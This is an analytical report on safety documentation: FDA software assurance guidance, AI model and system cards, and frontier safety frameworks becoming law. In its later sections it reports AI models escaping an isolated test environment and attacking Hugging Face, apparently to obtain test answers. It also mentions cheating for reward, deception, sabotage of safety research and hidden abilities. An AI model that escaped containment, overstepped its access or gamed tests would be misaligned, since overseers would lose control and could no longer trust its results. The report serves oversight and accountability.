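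Among respondents, 72% already had a validation policy that allowed a risk-based approach, which supports McDowall and Vicenty's point that firms already had permission to use one. In *Advancing the Transition to Computer Software Assurance*, an article about the draft, Davidson says adoption was slow because companies feared inspection findings and did not know how to apply "critical thinking" to validation. She adds that the FDA did not specify how much testing would satisfy an inspection. The current version does not specify this either, and it would be hard to write a measure that suited both a help menu and a steriliser.

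Legal advice may also slow the change. The law firm Hogan Lovells welcomes the guidance in *FDA finalizes computer software assurance guidance for production and quality system software* and tells companies to avoid unnecessary paperwork. But it also tells them to "document everything" and, in closing, not to "compromise on documentation". A cautious company could follow that advice by producing the same paperwork as before in digital form.

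The survey is a baseline at best, since it came three years before the final guidance. The FDA's public data on its inspection citations could help show what happened next but will be hard to interpret. Paragraph 820.70(i) no longer exists, so citations under it should fall whatever firms do. Even a real fall could mean better testing, more lenient investigators, or records too short to reveal a problem. A count of the software faults firms found before and after release would be much better evidence.

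### Could a short record hide a missing test?

The main worry about the guidance is that firms will cut testing along with paperwork. Some advisers already describe it in terms that could encourage this. The joint team's chart showed testing taking 80% of the time under CSA. But in Davidson's version, firms used to spend 80% of their effort on "documentation and testing", and CSA cuts that to 20%, with the rest going to critical thinking. KPMG says the FDA's draft emphasises critical thinking and assurance needs "as opposed to testing and documentation". A manager who read only Davidson's and KPMG's summaries might think the FDA wanted fewer tests.

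The guidance gives some protection. Firms still need objective evidence, and they must record what they tested, when, and what went wrong. The FDA expects more evidence when the possible harm is more serious. Several of the guidance's examples also call for demanding tests of low-risk software. In one, the tester tries to "break" a training system by deleting its audit trail, which is a much better test than confirming that the system works when used properly.

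A long file also never protected much against a weak test, as the 60 pages on the oven spreadsheet showed. If the tester lists the inputs on a single page, a reader can see much sooner that nobody tried a bad input. An investigator who doubted the result could ask the tester to repeat an hour's work on the spot, which would be impractical with five days of scripts.

The protection is weakest where a firm both rates a function as low-risk and relies on the vendor. In one of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer uses a program to analyse data on products and processes. It rates the program's connections to its databases as high-risk, because bad data could hide a trend that affects safety, and tests them with a detailed script. For the functions that query the data and draw the graphs, it assesses the system's capability, evaluates the supplier and installs the software, but does no further testing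 of its own. The supplier has validated those functions, and the manufacturer says it will not use them to inform quality decisions.

That is reasonable if the manufacturer keeps to the stated use. But it bought the program to understand how its products perform over time, and an engineer who sees a reassuring graph may well act on it. A faulty query could hide the same trend that a faulty connection could. The low rating depends on the manufacturer's own statement of intended use, and an investigator would have to watch how people use the graphs to check that statement.

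The vendor's certificates and descriptions of its testing procedures are themselves paperwork, and the FDA does not specifically ask the manufacturer to pick a requirement and trace it to a test that someone ran, as McDowall advised. Even excellent vendor testing cannot cover everything the manufacturer does with the program. Suppose, with invented figures, that the manufacturer's reports have a 4% chance of a serious fault, half of it from the vendor's code and half from the way the manufacturer set up its own queries. Perfect vendor testing would still leave a 2% chance. An hour of unscripted testing with the manufacturer's own data could find many of those remaining faults. The guidance allows that testing, but in this example the FDA accepts a record without it.

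## Model cards and system cards, 2018 to 2026

AI developers began documenting their models although no regulator required it. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that anyone releasing a trained model publish a one- or two-page record of its purpose and performance. The paper appeared as a preprint in 2018 and at a conference in January 2019. Most of its nine authors worked at Google, and they were responding to failures that people had discovered only after companies put models into use. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems could not detect her face. She later helped show that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Buyers could usually learn very little about such weaknesses from any documentation supplied with a model.

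### The nine sections of a model card

| Section | What the developer reports | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version and type of model | Users can't tell which version has a known fault |
| Intended use | Purposes, users and uses to avoid | People use a model for jobs its developers never had in mind |
| Factors | Groups of people, equipment and conditions that may affect results | A model may work badly for some people, or in poor light |
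| Metrics | Measures of performance, cut-off points and uncertainty | One accuracy figure can hide the kind of error that matters |
| Evaluation data | The test data and the reasons for choosing them | Easy or unrepresentative data make a model look better |
| Training data | The same for training data, where possible | A model can pick up biases from its data |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and combination of groups | A good average can hide bad results for a few |
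| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms and steps to reduce them | Developers may overlook the people a model could hurt |
| Caveats and recommendations | Gaps in the testing and further tests needed | Readers may assume that somebody tested everything |

A developer can't honestly fill in the quantitative section without measuring the model's results for each group separately, so the proposal required tests as well as documents. Mitchell and colleagues took these measurements for a smile detector and found that it wrongly labelled older men as smiling much more often than it did people in other groups. They also tested two versions of a program that rates how toxic a comment is. Some users had noticed that the first version performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". Mitchell and colleagues thought that writing model cards routinely might help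 developers find such faults earlier, which is similar to what supporters of safety cases say about safety cases.

Mitchell and colleagues also accepted that a card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty. They doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading reports of results, and wanted outside audits and adversarial testing as well.

### What developers leave out

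Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined 74,970 model repositories on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, as of October 2022. Only 32,111 had a model card, though these accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used a keyword search to identify which sections developers had filled in.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
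| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers usually described how they had trained the model, which they already knew, but were much less likely to fill in the sections that called for testing. Liang and colleagues detected results in only 26.9% of the evaluation sections that were filled in, which amounts to about 4% of all cards. Some developers may have put results elsewhere or tested without reporting it, so the study is a better measure of how often cards lacked results than of how often developers skipped testing.

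In the same study, one author, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each card took 40 minutes on average, enough time to summarise existing information but hardly enough to run a serious evaluation. Weekly downloads of these models then rose moderately compared with 92 similar models. A developer may therefore gain users from a fuller card without running a new test.

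Software can now do much of this writing. *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models could write cards from research papers, and found a trade-off between completeness and faithfulness to the source. Its completeness score counts how many of the expected fields a program fills, whether or not the contents are right, so a developer could score highly without testing or changing the model.

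*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found that over 90% of 100 Hugging Face cards covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics. About 65% covered safety evaluation, often superficially. These figures are higher than Liang and colleagues', but they don't show that cards improved, because the sample was much smaller and the categories were different.

Mamirov and colleagues also had three language models vote on whether the public documentation for 50 models was detailed, superficial or absent. The votes covered only the level of detail, so a weak test described in detail would have earned full marks. Leading developers such as Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI scored about 80%, while most developers scored below 60%. The largest gaps were in the documentation of deception tests, where the 50 models lost 148 of a possible 200 points, followed by hallucination (124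 points lost) and child safety (116).

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) covers machine-readable records of what goes into a model. In July 2026, these records listed datasets for 38,542 Hugging Face models but had no entries for intended use or ethical considerations. The format is probably the reason, since many developers discuss intended use in ordinary prose that a program may not recognise.

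### From two pages to 319

A model card describes a model, but most people use a model inside a product with filters, tools and instructions. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) credits Meta with formalising the idea of a system card, which covers the whole product. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that the two are one model with different safeguards. A test of the model alone would not show what an ordinary Fable user could get it to do.

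AI companies have no common format for documenting their models and systems. OpenAI and Anthropic use the name "system card" for their reports on new models. Microsoft publishes "transparency notes", and Google still calls its documents model cards. Meta has published 22 system cards that explain, among other things, how Facebook and Instagram rank posts.

Developers also added tests of behaviour and dangerous abilities, because a general-purpose model can do much more than a smile detector. It might help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network, or it might deceive its own users. OpenAI's GPT-5 card covered biological risk assessments, cybersecurity tests and attempts by several outside organisations to make the model misbehave. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 card also covered whether the model cheats on tasks to earn a reward.

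The reports have grown so long that even committed readers skip parts. A regular reviewer of these documents admitted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* to skipping various things in Anthropic's 319-page card of June 2026. Another card of more than 200 pages had appeared by September, and the review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* concentrated on what had changed. Haddon-Cave listed length first among the faults of military safety cases, but he objected to repetitive detail, whereas much of the cards' length comes from reporting many different tests.

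Developers also correct these cards after publishing them. Anthropic removed a quotation from its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview the day after releasing it, because the quotation had come from another model, Claude Opus 4.6. In June, Anthropic published a list of corrections to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 within two days of the card's release. OpenAI (2026) added results from updated alignment tests to its GPT-6 Astra card about three weeks after release. The errors suggest haste, but the corrections show that somebody was still checking the cards after publication, whereas nobody checked the Nimrod safety case once it was filed.

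Some of the tests have also affected decisions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. OpenAI says it significantly strengthened the model's protections as a result, though it still released the model. This is the company's own account, but OpenAI did publish an unwelcome result and act on it.

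### One claim in a Google card

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), published in February, is nine pages long. For ten items, including known limitations and safety policies, it refers readers to the card for the previous model, Gemini 3 Pro. Google took the same shortcut in its *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card in August.

The February card claims that the model "remains below alert thresholds" for machine learning research. Google worries that a model good enough at this work could greatly speed up AI development. It sets critical capability levels for such dangers and puts an alert threshold below each one to give early warning.

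The evidence for the claim comes from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Google tested the model in Deep Think mode, which uses more computing power on each question. The model averaged 1.27 on a scale adjusted for human performance, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. On a task to speed up a program that fine-tunes a language model, the model cut the running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human reference solution.

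Google does not give the number of runs, the time allowed or the spread of the scores. Suppose, with invented figures, that the alert threshold is 1.5 and scores typically vary by 0.8 from run to run. After ten runs, the average would have a standard error of about 0.25, so the true average could easily be above the threshold. After 100 runs, the standard error would be 0.08, and a true average of 1.5 would be very unlikely. A reader can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

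The card also omits the threshold, so nobody outside Google can tell how close the model came. If Google used METR's usual scale, on which the human reference solution scores 1, the model beat that solution on average and still stayed below the threshold. There may be a good reason for this, since a model can excel at short, well-defined tasks without being able to run a research programme, but Google doesn't give one in the card.

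It is also unclear what result would have stopped the release. Gemini 3.1 Pro crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks, as Gemini 3 Pro had. Google ran additional tests, concluded that the model was still below the critical level, and released it. A bad RE-Bench result would presumably have led to more testing too.

An outsider could run the published tasks on Gemini but would not know how to reproduce Google's conditions. For more detail, Google refers readers to the *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, which explains how Google DeepMind thinks about each risk but covers the earlier model.

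Google gave more detail about the abilities it was advertising. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation*, from the same month, reports that the company averaged its chemistry olympiad results over eight runs and compared the answers with reference solutions, and that independent experts validated the gold-medal result. Other developers sometimes report safety tests in similar detail. According to the consultancy blog Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's June card reports 200 attempts per scenario for one test of whether attackers can hijack the model with hidden instructions.

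### Late cards and the Deep Think update

A model card that comes out after the model can't help the first users decide whether to trust it. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a card. According to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025), a spokesperson said on 2 April that Google had run its safety evaluations before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later, Google still hadn't published the card. OpenAI had released Deep Research, a research tool, weeks before publishing its card. Critics also found Meta's safety report for Llama 4 too short.

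The campaign group PauseAI says in its *Open Letter Background Information* that Google published its first safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro almost a month after the public got access, and later mentioned outside testers without naming them. But by December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) was naming Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the outside experts it worked with to test its models, including Gemini 3.

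Google defended one release by pointing to tests of a different model. On 12 February 2026, it announced a "major upgrade" to Deep Think in *Gemini 3 Deep Think*. The upgraded version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google released no safety results with the upgrade, although it had published a separate card for an earlier version, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*.

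The Midas Project, a watchdog group, asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had done further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model "was safe to launch".

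A week after the upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, the company's announcement, called the new model the "upgraded core intelligence" behind the previous week's Deep Think results, so the first answer had been wrong. Subscribers to Google's Ultra plan and selected researchers had been using a new model for a week while the only published safety results were for its predecessor.

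Google's safety framework requires evaluations after a "material increase in performance", according to Gallagher. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google, after correcting its initial statement, maintained that the upgrade did not strictly trigger the framework but that it had tested the model anyway. He found both this argument and the delay unacceptable.

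Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, defended Google before the correction. He argued that anyone could get similar abilities by spending more on computing with an existing model, so developers should measure what a model can do with a large budget when they first release it. This is good advice about testing, but a weaker defence of Google, because Google had changed the underlying model as well as the mode.

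The results Google published that week were reassuring. The new model did not reach any of the critical levels, and once Google took computing costs into account, the model did considerably worse on cyberattack tests with Deep Think than without it. If the spokesperson was right, Google ran these tests before launch but published the results too late. But the card doesn't date the tests, so outsiders have to take Google's word for it.

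### What STREAM asks for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) is a reporting standard meant to give outsiders more to check. It was written after consultation with 23 experts from governments, universities, campaign and research groups, and AI companies, and covers question-and-answer tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Under the standard, developers should explain which threat a test concerns, show a sample question, and report how they prompted the model, how many runs they did and how human experts scored. They should also state what result would have changed their conclusion. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, they can show it to an independent body and publish that body's statement.

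*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025. The table shows the highest number of criteria the paper reports for any one test.

| Report | Criteria at least partly met | Criteria that applied |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 11 | 20 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | 11 | 23 |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 19 |

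All of the developers failed to meet the same seven criteria. None gave sample questions, a full account of how it had prompted the model, or a concrete result that would have overturned its conclusions. OpenAI set indicative thresholds but kept them internal. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but did not explain how it would combine the results into a decision.

These omissions can change what a result seems to mean. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest. For one test, though, the experts had answered a harder version.

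The scores depend partly on judgement, and all three scorers had helped write STREAM. They discussed disagreements as a group and invited the companies to object. They also chose reports that were unusually detailed for the time, so other developers would probably have scored lower. I found no published STREAM scores for the much longer cards of 2026.

### Too little detail, or too weak a test

A card can fail because the developer either reports too little or fully reports a test that could not have revealed the problem. Most of the evidence shows too little reporting. Many Hugging Face developers leave out evaluations, some large companies have published late, and even detailed reports have omitted information readers need to judge a result.

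Weak tests are harder to find from outside, partly because the details that would expose them are missing. The clearest example comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks a model to solve problems in laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, so o3 seemed no better at this work.

SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran both models on a harder version that required them to identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The single-answer version may have been too easy to separate them. The two versions also had slightly different questions, which could explain some of the gap.

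OpenAI had disclosed that it used the single-answer format, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method. More detail about the same test, such as the number of runs or the margin of error, would not have revealed the improvement. A developer could meet nearly every STREAM criterion with a test like this because, as McCaslin and colleagues explain, the standard assesses the quality of the reporting, not of the tests.

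This one case does not show that developers prefer easy tests. In the same report, OpenAI rewrote a multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols to make it harder and more realistic, requiring the model to answer in its own words.

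## AI safety frameworks become legal obligations, 2023 to 2026

A frontier safety framework is supposed to set out in advance how an AI developer will respond to the test results it later reports in a system card. Developers wrote the first frameworks voluntarily in 2023. By 2026 the European Union and three American states required them by law, and California could seek a fine from a large developer that violated its own framework.

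### A threshold, a test and a safeguard

Most frameworks use an if-then rule. The developer picks a dangerous ability, such as helping someone with little training make a biological weapon, and sets a capability threshold, the level at which that ability becomes too dangerous without certain safeguards. It then tests new models for the ability. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer must have those safeguards in place before releasing the model or, in some cases, training it further.

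Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by the non-profit SaferAI, describe a fuller version based on practice in aviation, nuclear power and banking. A developer following it would:

1. State the most risk it will accept, as a probability and severity of harm.
2. Choose a measurable sign of danger, such as a test score, and the level that triggers action.
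3. Choose a measurable sign that the safeguards work, and the level they must then reach.
4. Explain why safeguards at that level would keep the remaining risk acceptable.
5. Pause development or release if the safeguards fall short.

A developer might decide (these figures are invented) that once a model answers 60% of a set of virology questions correctly, its filters must stop 99% of attempts to get help with a weapon. If the filters stop only 95%, the developer doesn't release the model. The rule works only if the developer tests both the model and the filters well. If staff try only crude tricks on the filters, a 99% result is weak evidence that the filters would stop a skilled attacker.

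The threshold also needs a margin, because models improve between tests. Suppose the dangerous ability doubles every four months. In three months it grows by a factor of 2^(3/4), or about 1.7, so a developer that tests every three months has to act when a model reaches about 59% of the dangerous level. A developer that tests every six months has to act at about 35%, because the ability grows by a factor of about 2.8 between tests.

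Under this model, a bad test result should in principle change a decision, because the developer specifies the result and the decision before running the test. The Nimrod's safety assessors had no such rule for the hazards they left open.

### From company policies to law

Anthropic published the first of these policies, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own required safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

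Also in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised governments they would publish such frameworks, and a few more joined later. They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Stelling and colleagues found that twelve companies had published a framework. Six, including Mistral AI and Inflection AI, had not, and no government could penalise them for it.

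The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. They can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state with a law on safety frameworks and incident reports.

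| Rule | What the developer writes | What it tests | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | A public framework with thresholds for intolerable risk | Severe risks, by methods it chooses | Nobody with legal powers |
| EU Code of Practice | A framework and a report on each model, both for the EU's AI Office | Four named risks and any others it identifies, usually with outside evaluators | The AI Office, which can demand information and seek fines |
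| SB 53 | A public framework, and a public report with each new model | Catastrophic risks, by methods it chooses | The attorney general, who can sue, while the state's emergency office receives incident reports |
| RAISE Act | A public framework, much as in California | Catastrophic risks, by methods it chooses | A new office in the state's financial regulator, and the attorney general |

The EU Code goes furthest on testing. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. The Code also calls for measurable risk tiers. California and New York leave the choice of tests to the developer. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how it works.

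California's SB 53 covers catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, says the law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies the power to check their claims. The report adds that California still needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". For now, the state has no equivalent of the FDA investigators who inspect factories, and SB 53 does not require an independent audit, so an official who doubts a developer's test has to start from the developer's own account of it.

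### What twelve frameworks promised

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. Two researchers assigned the initial scores, and two others reviewed all 780. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%.

The researchers also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best promise any of the twelve companies had made on each criterion.

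| Area | Median | Best promises combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The gap is widest in governance, where a company could borrow practices from older industries. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. The best combined score is lowest for analysing and evaluating risks, which suggests that nobody in the industry knows how to do this well.

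Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many set thresholds using words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition, so a test could hardly show that a threshold had been crossed. Companies also left decisions for later, writing that they "may consider" a pause or promising to develop a safeguard without saying which one.

The researchers chose an aspirational benchmark drawn from industries with decades of practice, so a score of 34% does not mean a framework failed. They also scored Anthropic's policy as it stood in May 2025, before Anthropic rewrote it. SaferAI had helped G42, an Emirati company, write its framework, which came third. The researchers disclosed this and published their reasons for every score, so readers can check them.

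The study's most important limit, as the researchers point out, is that they scored companies' commitments, not their conduct. A careful company with a vague framework would score worse than one that made firm promises and ignored them. They cite xAI, which had committed to share its evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card. They also did not assess whether the promised processes were any good, so a company could earn marks for a threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model in time.

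xAI also shows how a threshold can disappear. Its draft framework contained specific ones. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded those for cyberattacks, and the final framework, published in August, left them out. This is not proof that the result caused the deletion, but anyone who read only the final version would not have known that the model had crossed a line.

### Why a vague promise becomes safer

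Stelling and colleagues gave lower marks for discretionary wording, but a law that fines a company for breaking its own framework gives the company a reason to prefer it. For example, a developer that promises to test its models every three months commits a violation if it waits until day 95. It can avoid almost any violation by promising to test "at appropriate intervals" instead.

Anthropic has been in this position. In October 2024, about a year after adopting its policy, it published a list of the ways it had fallen short of the policy's letter, which Anthropic (2026) still keeps on its page of policy updates:

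- It had finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It had replaced the autonomy tests named in the policy with others that it thought better, without first changing the policy.
- Some evaluations had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model.
- In one area, it had not designed the tests to establish the safety margin that the policy called for.

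The three-day delay hardly matters, and Anthropic said the delay had improved the evaluations. The missing techniques matter more, because a model that looks harmless in a half-hearted test may prove much more capable for a determined user. Anthropic judged the risk low in every case. It then doubled the interval between evaluations to six months and concluded that its policies needed more flexibility and that it needed a better way to track its compliance.

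Publishing that list in 2024 carried no legal risk. Under SB 53, a similar list could give the attorney general evidence for a case, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation "remains legally unclear". A cautious company might still do the review but keep it private, or write a framework so loose that the review finds nothing. Keeping the review private would deprive outsiders of useful evidence. Loosening the framework would be worse, because the company's own staff would lose a standard to measure themselves against.

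The fine is a fairly weak reason to do either. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the $500 million in annual revenue at which the law's main duties begin, and most leading developers earn far more than that. They probably worry more about bad publicity and the cost of a state investigation, much as device makers feared a Form 483 less than what could follow it.

SB 53 also contains some protection against empty frameworks. It lists subjects a framework must cover and bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it need not write vaguely in case the technology changes. But the law cannot easily penalise a company that covers a required subject but promises too little on it.

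Companies also loosened their frameworks before any fine could apply, so a law that fines them for breaches may strengthen this habit but cannot have created it. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic amended a footnote in its policy so that its security standard no longer required protection against model theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision.

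### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026. Chief executive Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach High cybersecurity risk under the company's Preparedness Framework. Within days the Midas Project, the watchdog that had questioned Google over Deep Think, accused OpenAI of violating the framework and therefore SB 53.

OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed about when OpenAI's framework required special safeguards. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework required them for models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent the models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that they were needed only when high cybersecurity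 risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that the model lacked this ability. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report it released with the model.

If the Midas Project read the rule correctly, the High rating was enough to trigger the safeguards. Under OpenAI's reading, whether they were required depended on the model's autonomy, which the company has said it has no definitive way to measure. It relied on proxy tests and its experts' judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That is a reason to doubt OpenAI's assessment, though a high rank among existing models does not show that a model has reached a particular threshold.

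OpenAI's reading of the rule may be the one the drafters intended. But the timing is awkward, because the company explained the rule in the same report it used to justify the release. In the terms used for the oven spreadsheet, it set the pass mark after seeing the result. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the campaign group Encode, said the rule did not look ambiguous to him.

OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and California does not appear to have announced a decision in the ten months since the allegation. The first public test of SB 53 has so far not settled how a court would read an unclear promise. A lawyer advising another developer could reasonably conclude that the unclear wording had helped OpenAI.

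### Separate documents for the regulator

Companies can also protect themselves by writing two documents, one that the law can hold them to and another that states their own aims. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, and kept its *Responsible Scaling Policy* alongside it. Stelling and colleagues chose to score the older policy because it was "more comprehensive". Anthropic calls that policy "our voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks" in the first sentence of the February 2026 version.

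This fits the prediction that a company will promise less where it can be fined. The evidence is weak, though, since a compliance document may be shorter simply because the law requires less.

OpenAI's case partly contradicts the prediction. The company published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, three months after the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) compares that framework with the Preparedness Framework.

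| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, according to OpenAI | The foundation of its approach to the most serious risks | To explain how its practices fit specific legal requirements |
| Ratings | Levels such as High and Critical | Tiers one to three in each category |
| Loss of control | Not assessed, according to the Midas Project | One of four categories |
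| Results for GPT-6 Astra | Critical for cybersecurity | No tiers published |

The legal document is the more specific of the two, at least on loss of control. The EU Code is a likely reason, since it names the same four risks as OpenAI's four categories and also calls for tiers. A law that specifies what a framework must contain can evidently get a company to make promises it had not made on its own. SB 53 alone might not have done so. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described that law's approach as "totally up to them to choose what the rules are".

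In September the Midas Project cited this specific promise when it alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times during the year by publishing no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied, and pointed to its system cards and safety frameworks.

OpenAI may have assigned the tiers without publishing them, and Nolan and Forlini do not report that the framework promised publication. But SB 53 requires a large developer's report on a new model to summarise the risk assessments carried out under its framework, so if OpenAI did assess loss of control, readers should have been able to find the result. Outsiders cannot tell whether it made that assessment. If it did not, it had written a document for regulators that had no effect on how it tested its models, which is very close to paper safety.

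OpenAI did run other tests, and it acted on some of the results. Its cybersecurity tests led to an incident in July 2026, when experimental models escaped from their isolated test environment and attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the tests. The attack lasted about two and a half days.

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not apply to the hacks, which Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called a mistake. It probably did not apply partly because the law sets a high bar for a catastrophe, and Hugging Face said the attackers had accessed only five customer datasets. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law.

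On 16 November 2026, the California Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI over the attack. The caption of its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and missed signs that its agents had escaped. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports a further allegation that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 losses of control during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27.

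No court has ruled on these claims. If the state proves them, they would show that a company's conduct differed from its assurances in a way nobody could have found by scoring its framework. They would also show that a developer can test a model's dangerous abilities seriously and still give a misleading account of how safely it runs the tests.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy as version 3.0. The old policy required safeguards to be in place at each capability threshold before the company went further. The new one turns most of that scheme into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic now commits to publishing a roadmap of safety goals, which it may revise, and regular risk reports, in which it makes its case for how large the risks from its models are. It no longer commits to pausing unilaterally if its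 safeguards fall short.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had worked with METR on the original idea in 2023. He argues that the old commitments worked well when they set an ambitious but achievable goal. Anthropic had promised to make its models hard to trick into helping with chemical or biological weapons. This required researchers to build better filters, engineers to run them cheaply, and sales staff to handle customers whose harmless questions the filters blocked. Karnofsky believes the company would not have managed it without a public promise that everyone knew about.

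He thinks the security promise had mixed results. Staff disagreed about whether it meant protecting the models from Anthropic's own technical employees, and the company may have put too much effort into a few prominent measures and neglected duller, more general ones.

Staff understood the next level to require protection against state-backed hackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would need that protection within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve it in time without stopping or greatly slowing development, perhaps for years. He thought a pause by Anthropic alone would do little good, because competitors would welcome it and carry on.

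Anthropic would have to pause if it declared that a model had crossed the threshold, which created what Karnofsky called enormous pressure to conclude from the tests that it had not. He does not think the company made any unreasonable calls, but he felt the pressure himself. He also warned that when people think a requirement is unreasonable, they may work hard to meet its letter and ignore its purpose.

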